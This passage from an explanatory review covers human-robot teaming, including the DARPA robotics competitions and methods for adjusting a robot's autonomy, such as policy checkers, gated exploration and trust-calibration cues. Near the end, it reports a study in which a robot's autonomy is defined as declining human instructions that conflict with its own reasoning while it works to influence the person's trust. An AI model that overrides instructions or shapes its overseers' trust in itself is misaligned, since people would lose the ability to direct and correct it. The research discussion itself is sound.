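Stubbs's thesis, *Robot-Proxy Grounding*, explains why better navigation doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. The rover lacks the scientists' specialized knowledge, so it can't ensure that its response to an unexpected event fits their goals. *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2006) reports that the science team made errors both in commanding the rover and in interpreting its data. Errors of interpretation can be especially hard to notice, because the rover may have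 returned a good photograph of the wrong thing.

Johnson and colleagues (2014) connect these findings to their three properties. The team's inability to watch the rover was a problem of observability, and its confusion about the rover's decisions was a problem of predictability. Directability was also limited in some situations, because only the rover could perform certain actions and the scientists had no authority over them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that better support for directing the rover would have helped, but nobody tested this during the study.

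Because Stubbs and colleagues observed a working project rather than assigning levels of autonomy at random, other changes over the two years, such as the scientists' growing experience, could have affected the misunderstandings. But the Atacama study and the Blocks World experiment have different weaknesses, and both found that people had more trouble following a machine when it made more of its own decisions. The Atacama study also shows that the problem occurs in real work, not only in a game from which experimenters had removed nearly all communication.

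### Do explanations improve calibration?

Explanations are meant to make a robot's decisions less opaque. They can help people tell when to rely on the robot, or simply persuade them to rely on it more. Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows how an operator might respond with no explanation and with each of two kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Right recommendations she accepts, out of 80 | Wrong recommendations she accepts, out of 20 | Her correct decisions, out of 100 |
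|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Informative | 76 | 6 | 90 |

Without an explanation, the operator accepts 70 per cent of both right and wrong recommendations. The persuasive explanation raises both rates to 90 per cent. She makes more correct decisions because the robot is usually right, but she is no better at spotting its mistakes. If accepting a wrong recommendation could flood a building, she would be safer without the explanation, because she would accept 14 wrong recommendations instead of 18. The informative explanation helps her distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. She accepts 82 recommendations with it, compared with 90 after the persuasive explanation, so a researcher who measured only how often she relied on the robot would wrongly prefer the persuasive explanation.

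An experiment that followed the Atacama study gives some evidence that feedback can be informative. In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) tested a "robot proxy", software that gives users feedback about their plans before the robot carries them out. People who used it did an exploration task better and more efficiently. They also had more accurate mental models of what the robot could do, which people need for well-calibrated trust.

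Users of the proxy also felt more effective and felt they were collaborating more with the robot. Persuasion alone could produce those feelings, but it would not make people's mental models more accurate. The timing of the feedback probably also helped. Someone who learns before the robot sets off that a plan won't work can still change it, whereas JPL's tool for explaining why Perseverance chose a path helps engineers only after the drive.

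In the experiments Yanco describes, feedback about a robot's confidence also improved people's decisions without raising their trust. But these results may not extend to robots that explain themselves in fluent sentences, because a fluent explanation can sound convincing even when wrong. If a camera reports "dust on lens, label unreadable", an operator has a good reason to check that result, whereas a paragraph about how carefully the robot examined the label may only reassure her.

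To test whether an explanation improves calibration, researchers have to include cases in which the robot is wrong. The agent in Blocks World would need some changes for such a test because it never made a mistake, so any message that persuaded people to rely on its work would look like an improvement.

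## What did robot competitions show?

Unlike the software agent in Blocks World, which never made a mistake, the robots in competitions run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made many, and their operators had to recover from them under time pressure. Competitions are useful evidence because every team attempts the same tasks under the same rules, and the builders don't control the test. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that behaviours that had worked perfectly in their laboratory failed or became erratic on an "identical" setup at a DARPA site.

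A ranking can't show why a team won, however, because each team brings its own software, operators and strategy, and often its own robot. If a wheeled robot that chooses its own path beats a walking robot whose operator places every footstep, it may have won because of its wheels rather than its autonomy.

### Picking up a virtual hose

Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified for DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013. TRACLabs, one of the competitors, reported only 22, perhaps because some qualifying teams did not compete. Each team controlled a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. It had to walk over mud, hills and debris. It also had to attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve, and to get into a car, drive it past obstacles and get out.

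Teams attempted five versions of each task and had 30 minutes for each attempt. DARPA withheld details such as the positions of objects until the event, and imposed a network delay of at least half a second. It ranked teams mainly on what they completed, but also on how much time and bandwidth they used. DARPA said it limited bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions.

The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) accepted the bandwidth penalty so that its operator could participate fully. Johnson and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the team, designed its system with a method they call coactive design, which makes interdependence the designer's main concern. Designers identify ways a person and a robot could share the work, build mechanisms to support some of them, and check how each mechanism affects the rest of the system. They repeat these steps as the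 design develops.

To find the options, designers divide a task into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and senses that each one requires. They then give every possible performer a colour. Green means the performer can do the subtask, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the necessary capacity but not enough, and red that it has none. The designers also rate everyone else as a helper, using the same colours with different meanings. Orange marks help the performer needs, yellow marks help that would make it more reliable, and green marks help that would make it more efficient. Red means no help is possible.

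For the first part of the hose task, the main options were these:

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | The operator | The robot, by sending video | The video, and a way to tell the robot where the hose is |
| Plan the walk to the hose | The robot, once it knows where the hose is | The operator, by correcting the hose's marked position | The marked position drawn over the sensor data, so that errors show |
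| Take the steps and keep its balance | The robot | Hardly anyone, because of the delay | Little, since the operator cannot react in time |
| Position the hand | Either, but neither with full reliability | Each can help the other | Which arm positions are possible and where the hand can grip |
| Check the grasp | The operator | The robot, by sending its estimated position | A view from any angle, because the hand hides the hose |

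The table showed the team which options it had. Nobody could balance the robot by remote control with a half-second delay, so the team put a lot of effort into the robot's walking software. The team could have written software to recognize the hose, but expected it would never be as reliable as the operator. Either the robot or the operator could position the hand, so the operator could try if the robot failed.

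The operator worked mostly in a three-dimensional model of the scene, dragging a virtual hose onto the place where the sensors showed the real one. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the operator could see that the virtual hose no longer lined up with the sensor data and drag it back. The five hose runs needed 34 of these adjustments, any of which might have prevented a failure.

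A virtual arm previewed a position in green if the robot could reach it and in red if it couldn't. The operator used this preview for 99 per cent of arm commands. The other 1 per cent controlled joints individually. The team would have failed three of the five runs if a designer had removed individual joint control because it was rarely used.

The team's attempt to automate the grasp shows how a new mechanism can damage the rest of a system. The team recorded a successful grasp and lift as a script, which the robot played back. The robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either, so the robot's attempts often failed. The team changed the script to run one step at a time and display the next action. But the operator could still only abort a failing script and start again, so the team added ways to change, repeat or skip a step.

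The robot ran an average of ten of these scripts in each hose run, and half of them needed no intervention. The operator averaged nine pauses and seven corrections per run. Even so, 8 of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time by retrying or using another approach. If any failure had ended the run, a run of ten scripts, each with an 84 per cent chance of success, would have finished about 17 per cent of the time (0.84¹⁰). The operator's ability to intervene therefore probably mattered more than the reliability of any one script.

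IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 34. Among the nine teams in the published results, TRACLabs ranked first on the speed measure but scored only 30 points, and three teams saved more bandwidth than IHMC. IHMC's robot also fell 12 times, so its score depended heavily on recovering from falls.

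The result is good evidence that a team can win with close human involvement even when the contest's rules favour autonomy. It is weaker evidence for coactive design, because no team used the same robot software and operator without the method. Johnson and colleagues were also reviewing their own work, and they acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without coactive design.

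### Working with less communication

At the physical trials in December 2013, 16 teams had half an hour for each task. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* describes robots tethered to power supplies and in constant communication with their operators, who could reset them between tasks. DARPA deliberately limited the quality of the connection. Only 13 teams scored any points, and only three scored more than half of those available.

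The rules were harder at the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, where 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks. A 9600-baud connection stayed open throughout, but during some tasks operators received camera images and laser scans much less often. If the slow connection carried 9600 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte photograph would take about 83 seconds to arrive, while 30 joint angles at 16 bits each would take a twentieth of a second. An operator could therefore keep track of the robot's posture even when they couldn't see what was in front of it.

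Boston Engineering (2022), which led an evaluation of how people and robots worked together at both events, describes how teams used this. Some drew two robots in the last scan they had received, one at the robot's position when it took the scan and the other at its current position, estimated from its joint readings. IHMC's operator placed a virtual valve in the old scan and moved the robot's hand relative to it, so the robot could turn the real valve with very few new images.

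The method works only if the surroundings stay still and the robot can track its own movements accurately. When a robot's position had drifted, it sometimes made its grasping motion beside the valve instead of around it.

The operators on these teams kept control of the plan, and their robots only had to be able to carry out the next few movements while nobody could see them properly. The data limits therefore rewarded autonomy less than DARPA had intended. Boston Engineering found little correlation between how autonomous a team's robot was and how well the team performed. Some successful teams adapted their operators' work to the limits, while others did not base their methods on them at all.

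The slow connection, which never closed, may be one reason. Atkeson and colleagues think teams relied too much on it and on the operator to compensate for weak perception and autonomy. If the robots had lost contact completely, they would have had to do more on their own, as two unplanned failures showed. The team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University (WPI-CMU) lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where it should have had full communication. Carnegie Mellon's other entry, the tracked robot CHIMP, reportedly lost contact during several tasks and crashed its car.

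Atkeson and colleagues believe that CHIMP could easily have stopped the car by itself, or even driven the whole course. If so, the robot was able to act but had no instruction to do so. Its team could have given it authority that applied only when the connection failed, which would have had no drawback while the connection worked.

### Who controlled what

Atkeson and colleagues found that teams at the finals had used autonomy in surprisingly similar ways, although the Japanese press blamed a lack of autonomy for the poor results of Japan's teams. Operators typically pointed out objects in images or scans, and many robots then worked out the objects' exact location and size. Robots planned their own walking, and operators could correct it. The Atlas robots all balanced by themselves. Every robot had some autonomy, but none was fully autonomous, even within a single task. Some commentators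 were disappointed that the robots were not more autonomous.

The evaluators graded control by the effort it required from the operator. At the lowest level for walking, the operator chose a destination and the robot generated the footsteps. At the middle level, she gave directions or started a prepared movement. At the highest, she placed or adjusted individual footsteps. Every team that the evaluators observed crossing a course of tilted concrete blocks used the highest level, though some teams' robots first proposed a set of footsteps. A fall from the blocks could be severe, so checking every step was probably worth the time.

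Teams could choose to clear a path through debris instead. They did this with waypoints or simple directions, and took 4 minutes 47 seconds on average, compared with 7 minutes 40 seconds on the blocks. The robots in the debris rolled on stable bases and pushed objects aside, while those on the blocks had to balance on two legs. Because the task, the robot's body and the method of control all changed together, the difference in times does not show that giving the robot more freedom made the work faster.

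The highest-placed teams also differed in how much autonomy they gave their robots. The Robot Report describes second-placed IHMC as using a "sliding scale" of autonomy, in which the operator could take over when the robot was stuck or expected trouble. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue, the team behind CHIMP, came third with a similar approach. Team NimbRo finished fourth with more direct control, with nine people handling different parts of the work. TRACLabs, which kept its operator involved as much as possible, came ninth.

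A score also doesn't show how many operators a team needs. If one team needs nine operators to earn the same points as a team that needs two, its robot is less self-sufficient, but the two teams rank equally. An employer choosing between their robots would need to know the number of operators as well as the points.

The robot's body had a clearer effect on performance than the amount of autonomy. Boston Engineering compared seven robots that could stand or roll on a stable base with 16 that always had to balance actively:

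| Measure | Stable base | Active balance |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the door task | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Falls per attempt at a movement task | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt at a handling task | 0% | 6.7% |
| Time to turn the valve, relative to the average | 49.8% | 121.5% |

Robots with stable bases took four of the top five places, and an operator who doesn't have to manage balance can pay more attention to the task. But two of the seven stable robots scored no points, while one of the robots that had to balance completed all eight tasks. The differences in the table are statistically significant, but the tests counted attempts rather than robots. Repeated attempts by one robot are not independent, so the tests probably overstate how certain the comparison is.

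In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017), Norton, Ober and colleagues studied 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms. They concluded that teams did better when they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors in displays that the operator could view from different positions. Yanco and colleagues had earlier analysed the trials, where operators put a lot of effort into developing a shared understanding of the scene with the robot.

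Teams that rehearsed movements in simulation before the robot made them also tended to do better. Among highly trained teams, those that rehearsed were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks, according to Boston Engineering. In another comparison, among teams with good technique, those that rehearsed completed more tasks but also had more incidents, perhaps because they reached more of the difficult tasks, where more could go wrong.

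### Falls and operator errors

A team whose robot fell at the finals lost ten minutes of its hour before it could continue. A one-minute check therefore saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a fall by more than ten percentage points, even ignoring damage. Damage could set a team back much further. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Team HKU's Atlas fell in the first hours of the first day and apparently never recovered.

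All of the top six teams made serious operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they moved too fast, but hurrying caused trouble for the operators, even though many had practised for months. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were responsible for much of the robots' good performance and many of their failures, and that improving how people and robots interact would be the most cost-effective research.

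These findings come from videos and the teams' voluntary reports, and the researchers were competitors. They show that operator errors were common among the best teams, but not what share of all failures those errors caused. Robots and their software failed too. One robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres, and a software bug helped cause IHMC's fall on the stairs. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

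WPI-CMU had the only Atlas that did not fall during the finals. Its controller estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and stopped the robot when it seemed to be pushing itself off balance. This gave a remote operator the chance to step in, as Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *No Falls, No Resets*. The robot nearly pushed itself over during the drill task, but the controller froze it and the operator moved it back to safety.

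The controller's authority was narrow but valuable. It could interrupt an action its operator had ordered, but the operator decided what to do next. MIT's robot had more authority in an emergency, because it could take a quick step by itself when it detected that it was about to fall. Stopping to wait for the operator works only while a robot is stable, because a falling robot has to move before anyone can respond.

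It is difficult to say how much the automatic stop contributed to WPI-CMU's record, because the team also took two other precautions. It had decided to aim for points rather than speed, and its first run finished with only about 30 seconds left. Boston Engineering also gives some of the credit to cameras on the robot's knees, which let the operator compare the planned footsteps with the real ones.

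Operators can also misjudge a robot because it has changed since they last tested it. After their robot's second run, IHMC's operators, who were in a garage away from the course, used a command still on their screen to make it do a celebratory walk. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reports that the robot lurched to one side because falls the day before had damaged its hip.

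Even robot builders struggle to predict how well their robots will do. In interviews before the finals, teams predicted their own scores correctly only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for random predictions. The evaluators' formula, based on the teams' methods and preparation, was right within one point 71 per cent of the time. These figures show poor calibration but not necessarily overconfidence, because a wrong prediction may be too high or too low.

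Some teams doubted their robots. IHMC and WPI-CMU did not practise most of the tasks at the rehearsal because DARPA did not allow safety ropes. Atkeson and colleagues write that their team did not have enough faith in its software or robot, and believed a fall would destroy the robot. Their caution protected an expensive machine, but it meant they missed practice under realistic conditions, which might have given them better grounds for trust.

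The ranking is an even weaker guide to whether a robot could have worked in a place too dangerous for people. Atkeson and colleagues found only two teams, CHIMP's and their own, that attempted every task and would have survived both days without anyone physically rescuing the robot. The winner, KAIST, was not one of them. CHIMP had fallen in the doorway, but it changed its posture, got up by itself and finished the task. The researchers had an interest in this result, but whether a robot needs physical rescue is a good test of self-sufficiency because a disaster team may have no one to send in.

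Even these two robots had an easier job than they would have at a real disaster. Teams knew the dimensions of most objects in advance and had programmed their robots to use those measurements. DARPA added one surprise task each day, but teams knew the possible tasks. IHMC's final report describes later research to make Atlas walk more robustly and do more of each task autonomously, so that it could do tasks beyond those in the competition. The team had won the virtual contest by supporting its operator, but it still thought greater autonomy was worth developing.

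### One supervisor underground

At the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021, robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. A team earned a point for each object it identified and located to within five metres. Only one member of each team could direct the robots during the run, so that person had to supervise several at once.

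Rock and distance often cut off radio contact, so a robot that waited for instructions could have spent much of the hour standing still. The robots therefore had to explore and map by themselves, and many placed small radio relays along the way. When a robot was in contact, its supervisor could redirect it or check that a detected object was real before reporting it.

A robot out of contact also had to decide when to come back. Suppose it finds a backpack 8 minutes from radio range with 15 minutes left. If it keeps searching for more than 7 minutes, it will not return in time and the team will earn nothing for the backpack. The supervisor can't make this decision because she doesn't know the robot has found anything. She can only decide beforehand how long it may stay away.

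The supervisor's time was limited as well. If she had six robots for an hour, she could give each no more than ten minutes on average, and checking possible finds would use some of that. While she helped one robot, another might be waiting for her. Spending five minutes to free a stuck robot is worthwhile if the robot then finds two more objects, but not if three correct finds go unreported in the meantime.

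The teams CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied with 23 points out of 40, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. These scores measure how well each supervisor and group of robots did together, but not how many points the supervisor's interventions gained or lost. To estimate that, researchers could replay the recorded runs in simulation with and without each intervention, and compare how many objects the robots found and reported in time.

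## How can a robot's authority follow its capability?

In the Subterranean Challenge, a supervisor had to decide in advance how long a robot could stay out of radio contact, and the limit stayed the same whatever the robot found. Adjustable autonomy lets people change such limits while a robot is working. Bradshaw and colleagues' 2004 chapter distinguishes four things people can change: permissions, obligations, possibilities and capabilities.

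The manager of the pumping station could change her inspection robot's permissions, its obligations, what is possible for it, and its capability. Letting it close valves after a series of successful tests changes its permissions, and telling it to report every ten minutes instead of every hour changes its obligations. Unlocking a storeroom changes what is possible, because the robot can then go in with the same skills and under the same rules. Fitting a sampling tool changes its capability.

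Some of these changes are much quicker than others. If dust covers the robot's camera at night, its capability falls at once, and nobody may be there to clean the lens until morning. The manager needs only seconds to withdraw the robot's permission to close valves, and she can restore it later. She can also combine different kinds of change. If she forbids the robot to enter the control room and also locks the door, the lock keeps it out even if it mistakes that door for a different one.

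### Rules outside the robot's program

A manager can change a robot's permissions without rewriting its program. Engineers can put a separate program between the robot's planner and its motors to check every command against a list of rules. Suppose one rule lets the robot close a valve only when a technician is on site. When the planner sends a command to close valve 4, the checking program checks the staff register. If a technician is there, it passes the command to the robot's arm. Otherwise it blocks the command and sends the planner the reason. When the manager changes the rule, the change applies to the next command, even if a fault makes the planner keep sending the command to close the valve. Bradshaw's group built a set of software services called KAoS to manage such policies.

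Outside enforcement is better at preventing actions than at causing them. The checking program can stop a forbidden command, but if the robot misses a required inspection, the program can only detect the missed deadline and alert someone. It also needs data about every condition in its rules, so a rule that applies only when the floor is dry cannot be enforced without a way to detect water. A planner without access to the rules may also waste time on plans that the checking program will block.

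Even perfect enforcement leaves the manager to decide when a rule should change.

### Learning how much help to ask for

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that learns from people's responses how much help a robot should seek. For each step, the planner chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. The paper's main example has four levels. At the "no autonomy" level, a person does the job. At "verified", the robot must get approval before it acts. At "supervised", it acts while a person watches and can take over. At "unsupervised", it acts alone.

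People first specify which levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each situation. Basich and colleagues recommend stricter limits where a failure would be more serious. Their simulated campus delivery robot could cross open ground unsupervised from the start, but at doors and road crossings it had to ask for approval or leave the action to a person.

The robot then records how people respond. They can approve or refuse a request at the verified level, and override the robot or leave it alone at the supervised level. The robot uses these records to estimate how likely each response is in a given situation. It combines the estimates with penalties for the action itself, for operating at each level and for the burden on the person who helps. It then picks the permitted level with the lowest expected total penalty.

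Suppose a delivery robot reaches a green door. The robot can open it in 1 minute, while a person would need 10 minutes to come and open it. Asking for approval takes 2 minutes, and watching the robot on camera takes 1 minute of someone's time. If a person refuses the request or overrides the robot, somebody has to come and open the door. Let p be the robot's estimate of the chance of approval, and q its estimate of the chance of an override.

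| Level | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 |
| Verified | 2 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 12 − 9p |
| Supervised | 1 + (1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 = 2 + 9q |
| Unsupervised | 1 |

At first the robot may use only the "no autonomy" and verified levels. It has received one approval and four refusals at green doors, so a simple estimate of p is 1/5. Asking would take 12 − 9 × 0.2, or 10.2 minutes on average, slightly longer than calling a person straight away. But a robot that stopped asking would never find out that people had changed their minds, so the planner sometimes tries another level. If the robot asks once more and a person approves, its estimate rises to 2/6 and the average time for asking falls to 9 minutes. Asking is quicker than calling a person whenever p is above 2/9, so the robot will ask from then on.

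Giving a robot more freedom does not always save time. Suppose people approve nine in ten of its requests but override it three times in ten when they watch it work. Asking for approval then takes 3.9 minutes on average and supervised operation takes 4.7, so the robot should keep asking.

In *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the robot cannot extend its own permissions. When a forbidden level of autonomy next to one of its permitted levels looks worth trying, the robot has to ask a person to allow it, a procedure called gated exploration. In the paper's example, a car is allowed to overtake a parked truck only under supervision. It learns that its driver hardly ever overrides it in daylight with clear visibility and little traffic, so it asks to overtake unsupervised in those conditions.

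In the 2020 simulation, the delivery robot repeated one route. On its first trip it asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions and performed 41.7 per cent unsupervised. By trip 150 it performed 87.5 per cent unsupervised and left the other 12.5 per cent to a person. It needed about 275 human responses to learn this. When the start and destination changed on every trip, it needed about 375 responses and 450 trips to choose nearly the best level of autonomy across the campus. These numbers are small enough to be practical, but the researchers assumed that people respond consistently and keep the same standards.

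### Approval is not proof of competence

The method's weakness is that the robot learns what people will allow, which may differ from what it can do. Basich and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". They define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how people respond, so their measure depends on both the robot and its supervisor.

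Suppose the robot can open 95 per cent of green doors. One supervisor once saw an older model break a handle and approves only one request in ten. Asking her takes 11.1 minutes on average, so the robot calls a person every time instead. Another supervisor approves every request, including those for doors the robot can't open, and the robot soon asks him for more freedom. The robot has predicted both supervisors correctly, but the first under-uses it and the second over-trusts it.

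A lack of overrides is even harder to interpret than approval, because the supervisor may not be looking. The planner still treats it as a sign that she has no objection. If Uber's test car in Tempe had learned this way, the time its operator spent watching her phone would have counted as evidence in the car's favour.

Basich and colleagues prove that a robot using gated exploration will never act at a level its supervisor would not allow, as long as its initial permissions are also ones the supervisor would allow. This property, which they call "level-safety", stops the robot from exceeding its authority. People are still at risk if the supervisor grants the robot too much authority.

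People also override machines for reasons that have nothing to do with competence. A car may be right to wait behind an obstacle while another vehicle approaches, but its driver may take over because a queue is forming behind her. Researchers found different patterns in the overrides of two safety drivers of a prototype car. One feature of the driving situation had a correlation of −0.15 with a type of override by one driver and +0.26 with the same type by the other. Two drivers are too few to show how much people differ in general, but a car that had learned from one could wrongly predict the other's overrides.

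People's responses sometimes seem inconsistent because the robot does not record a relevant detail. If it can push doors open but not pull them, and does not record which kind it is facing, sensible approvals and refusals will look random in its data. The 2022 system therefore searches the robot's unused data for details that explain people's responses. This would help with the doors, but it would also help the robot learn people's mistaken beliefs. If a supervisor wrongly believes that rain affects the robot's grip indoors and refuses on wet days, the robot will learn to predict refusals in the rain.

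In the earlier paper, Basich and colleagues suggest common standards for giving feedback and an initial training period in which people watch the robot work. Recording outcomes separately from approvals would also help. If the wary supervisor approved 10 per cent of requests but the robot succeeded in 95 per cent of its attempts, her manager could see from the log that more engineering would not solve the problem.

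### Robots that estimate their own chances

A robot can also give people evidence before they decide. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) sets out a framework for this, factorized machine self-confidence, in which a machine assesses its knowledge of the world and of itself, and its ability to reason about and carry out a task. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested one part of the framework, the robot's estimate of how well a task will turn out.

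In one study, 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself, and craters ended the task in failure. Before some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations and compared the rewards that met a minimum standard with those that fell short. It then reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received these reports and others received random ones. Everyone also did some tasks without any report.

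Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. The effect size (Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one) was 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the association between outcomes and how well the robot drove. But the 0.22 covers successes, failures and abandoned tasks together. Participants abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so some of the improvement came from giving up sooner.

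Participants lost 5 points for a failure and 3 for abandoning a task, so someone who would otherwise let the robot drive all the way should abandon the task if the robot's chance of failure was above 60 per cent. Driving 30 squares by hand also lost them 3 points. A search team might value the same reports less if abandoning a task meant leaving someone trapped.

Informed reports did not significantly raise participants' trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). The quality of its driving strongly affected both, by more than one standard deviation for capability and exactly one for reliability. This is encouraging, because a report that warns people about a hard task should improve their decisions without making them trust the robot more in general. The comparison of reports counted 904 tasks, but each participant did several, so the statistical tests probably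 overstate how certain the result is.

A robot's forecast is only as reliable as the model behind it. In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, the robot simulated the same grid it was about to cross. A robot whose map left out a crater could run 100 successful simulations, report very good confidence, and then fall in. The wider framework also covers whether the robot's model is valid for the task, but this experiment did not test that.

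### Cues when trust looks wrong

People can find constant reports burdensome or stop noticing them. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) instead gave people a cue only when their behaviour suggested that they trusted a machine too much or too little. In an online experiment, 116 participants used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, and the reliability of its automatic inspection could change with the weather.

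Suppose the drone finds 60 per cent of potholes in the rain and a person looking at the same pictures finds 80 per cent. If she leaves the inspection to the drone, she seems to trust it too much, and a cue prompts her to reconsider. A cue also prompts her to reconsider if she insists on checking by eye in clear weather, when the drone does better than she does. Okamura and Yamada tried four types of cue. According to a later study, *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, offering cues in this way improved both trust and team performance.

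To use the method outside a simulation, the drone would need an estimate of its own reliability in the current weather, which raises the problem of self-assessment again. It would also have to infer the operator's trust from her reliance on it, so it might interrupt her when she was just too busy to inspect the pictures herself. A later method called Pred-RC addresses part of this problem by predicting how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue. When the machine is likely to fail, a cue that would lower that chance from 90 to 50 per cent is worth showing, but one that would lower it only to 88 per cent probably isn't.

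Asking people whether they trust a robot the right amount would not replace such methods. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a 2026 paper on AI advice, distinguishes between whether people's trust fits a system's performance and whether they believe it does, and notes that people can have high trust that is poorly calibrated. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, a 2026 review, recommends that systems show their uncertainty and explain why their confidence is low. Neither paper presents these points as findings about robots, whose users may have only seconds to read an explanation.

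### Changing the level automatically

With reports and cues, people decide how much freedom to give a machine, but the machine can also adjust its own level of autonomy as the situation changes. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) compared this approach with four fixed levels. Fifty people played a computer game in which they and an agent, shown as a robot, sorted deliveries in an office. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could reach the labels for them, so they had to cooperate. Ten people played under each condition, for three rounds of eight minutes.

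At the highest fixed level, the agent changed tasks without asking. At the moderate level it suggested a change and waited for confirmation, at the low level it asked what to do, and at the lowest it waited for commands. The adaptive agent switched between these levels using rules the researchers had written. It brought a label if it was confident about which colour its partner needed, and asked if it was less sure. It could question a command once, but its partner always had the final say.

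| Condition | Average team score | Commands from the person per round | How intelligent the agent seemed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 206 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Low | 197 | 31 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | 203 | 19 | 2.6 |
| High | 211 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | 220 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

According to the abstract, teams performed best with the adaptive agent, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. The adaptive agent's lead over the highly autonomous one was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a difference that small would require about 250 independent scores in each condition, and this study had 30 from ten people. Teams with the adaptive or highly autonomous agent did accept significantly more deliveries than the others. Participants rated the adaptive agent as more intelligent than the others, but only its lead over the agent with no autonomy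 was significant.

Mistakes in the game may have been too easy to fix for a benefit to show. When the highly autonomous agent brought a label of the wrong colour, people usually found a document to match it or told the agent to bring another label. An agent that holds back at the right times is more useful when its mistakes are hard to undo.

People responded to only 27 per cent of the agent's questions at the low level, and some reported missing messages because they were concentrating on their own work. They also resented suggestions that they change what they were doing. This is a serious problem for a robot that learns from approvals, because it could treat silence from busy people as distrust. Suppose people would approve 80 per cent of a delivery robot's requests if they answered them all, but they answer only 27 per cent. If the robot counts silence as refusal, its estimate of approval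 will be about 0.22, just too low for it to keep asking at the green door.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, base a robot's autonomy on trust instead. They measure autonomy as the chance that a robot will not follow an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning. In their simulated rescue, for example, a person may send a robot to one building when it has detected a gas leak in another. The robot uses the timing and pattern of the person's messages to infer how much they trust it, and takes this into account when it adjusts its autonomy. It also tries to build and repair trust, for example by explaining why its priorities have changed. Li and Zhang report that, in a user study, their method did better than one that ignored trust, both on the task and in people's acceptance of the robot.

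Matching a robot's freedom to a person's trust should prevent unwelcome surprises, but that freedom will match the robot's capability only if the trust is well calibrated. A person who overestimates the robot would give it more freedom to disobey, even when its gas sensor is faulty. A robot that can influence trust as well as respond to it therefore needs a separate check on its competence.

### Keeping track of who is in charge

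People have to notice every change in a robot's authority. If a robot changes level 20 times an hour and its operator notices 95 per cent of the changes, she will miss about one an hour. She may then wait for the robot to act while it is waiting for her, or take over a task that it is already doing. In Desai and colleagues' experiments, more switching also went with more work.

The shared-workspace researchers limited their agent to four levels partly because people would struggle to keep adjusting to ten. They did not test whether participants knew which level the adaptive agent was using. Its ratings for cooperation were good, but people can like a partner without being able to predict what it will do next.

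Basich and colleagues (2022) suggest adding a small penalty each time a robot changes autonomy level. In the green door example, after one favourable response, asking for approval was expected to take 1 minute less than calling a person. If changing level causes 1.5 minutes of confusion, the change is not worth making for one door, but it is for a corridor with five. The robot would then change once and stay at the new level instead of switching back and forth as its estimate moves around the threshold.

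The timing of a change in authority matters as much as the number of changes. A manager can widen a robot's permissions between jobs, after reviewing its record, and tell everyone who works with it. A sudden loss of capability needs an immediate response, but handing control to someone who isn't ready may be worse than letting the robot continue. Basich and colleagues allowed for this in their simulation of a car passing an obstacle. Before entering the oncoming lane, the car had to get approval or let a person drive. Once it was in that lane, it could no longer stop safely and wait for an answer, so they removed the option of asking and required it to drive under supervision, with a person ready to take over.

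## Does the distinction hold for software agents?

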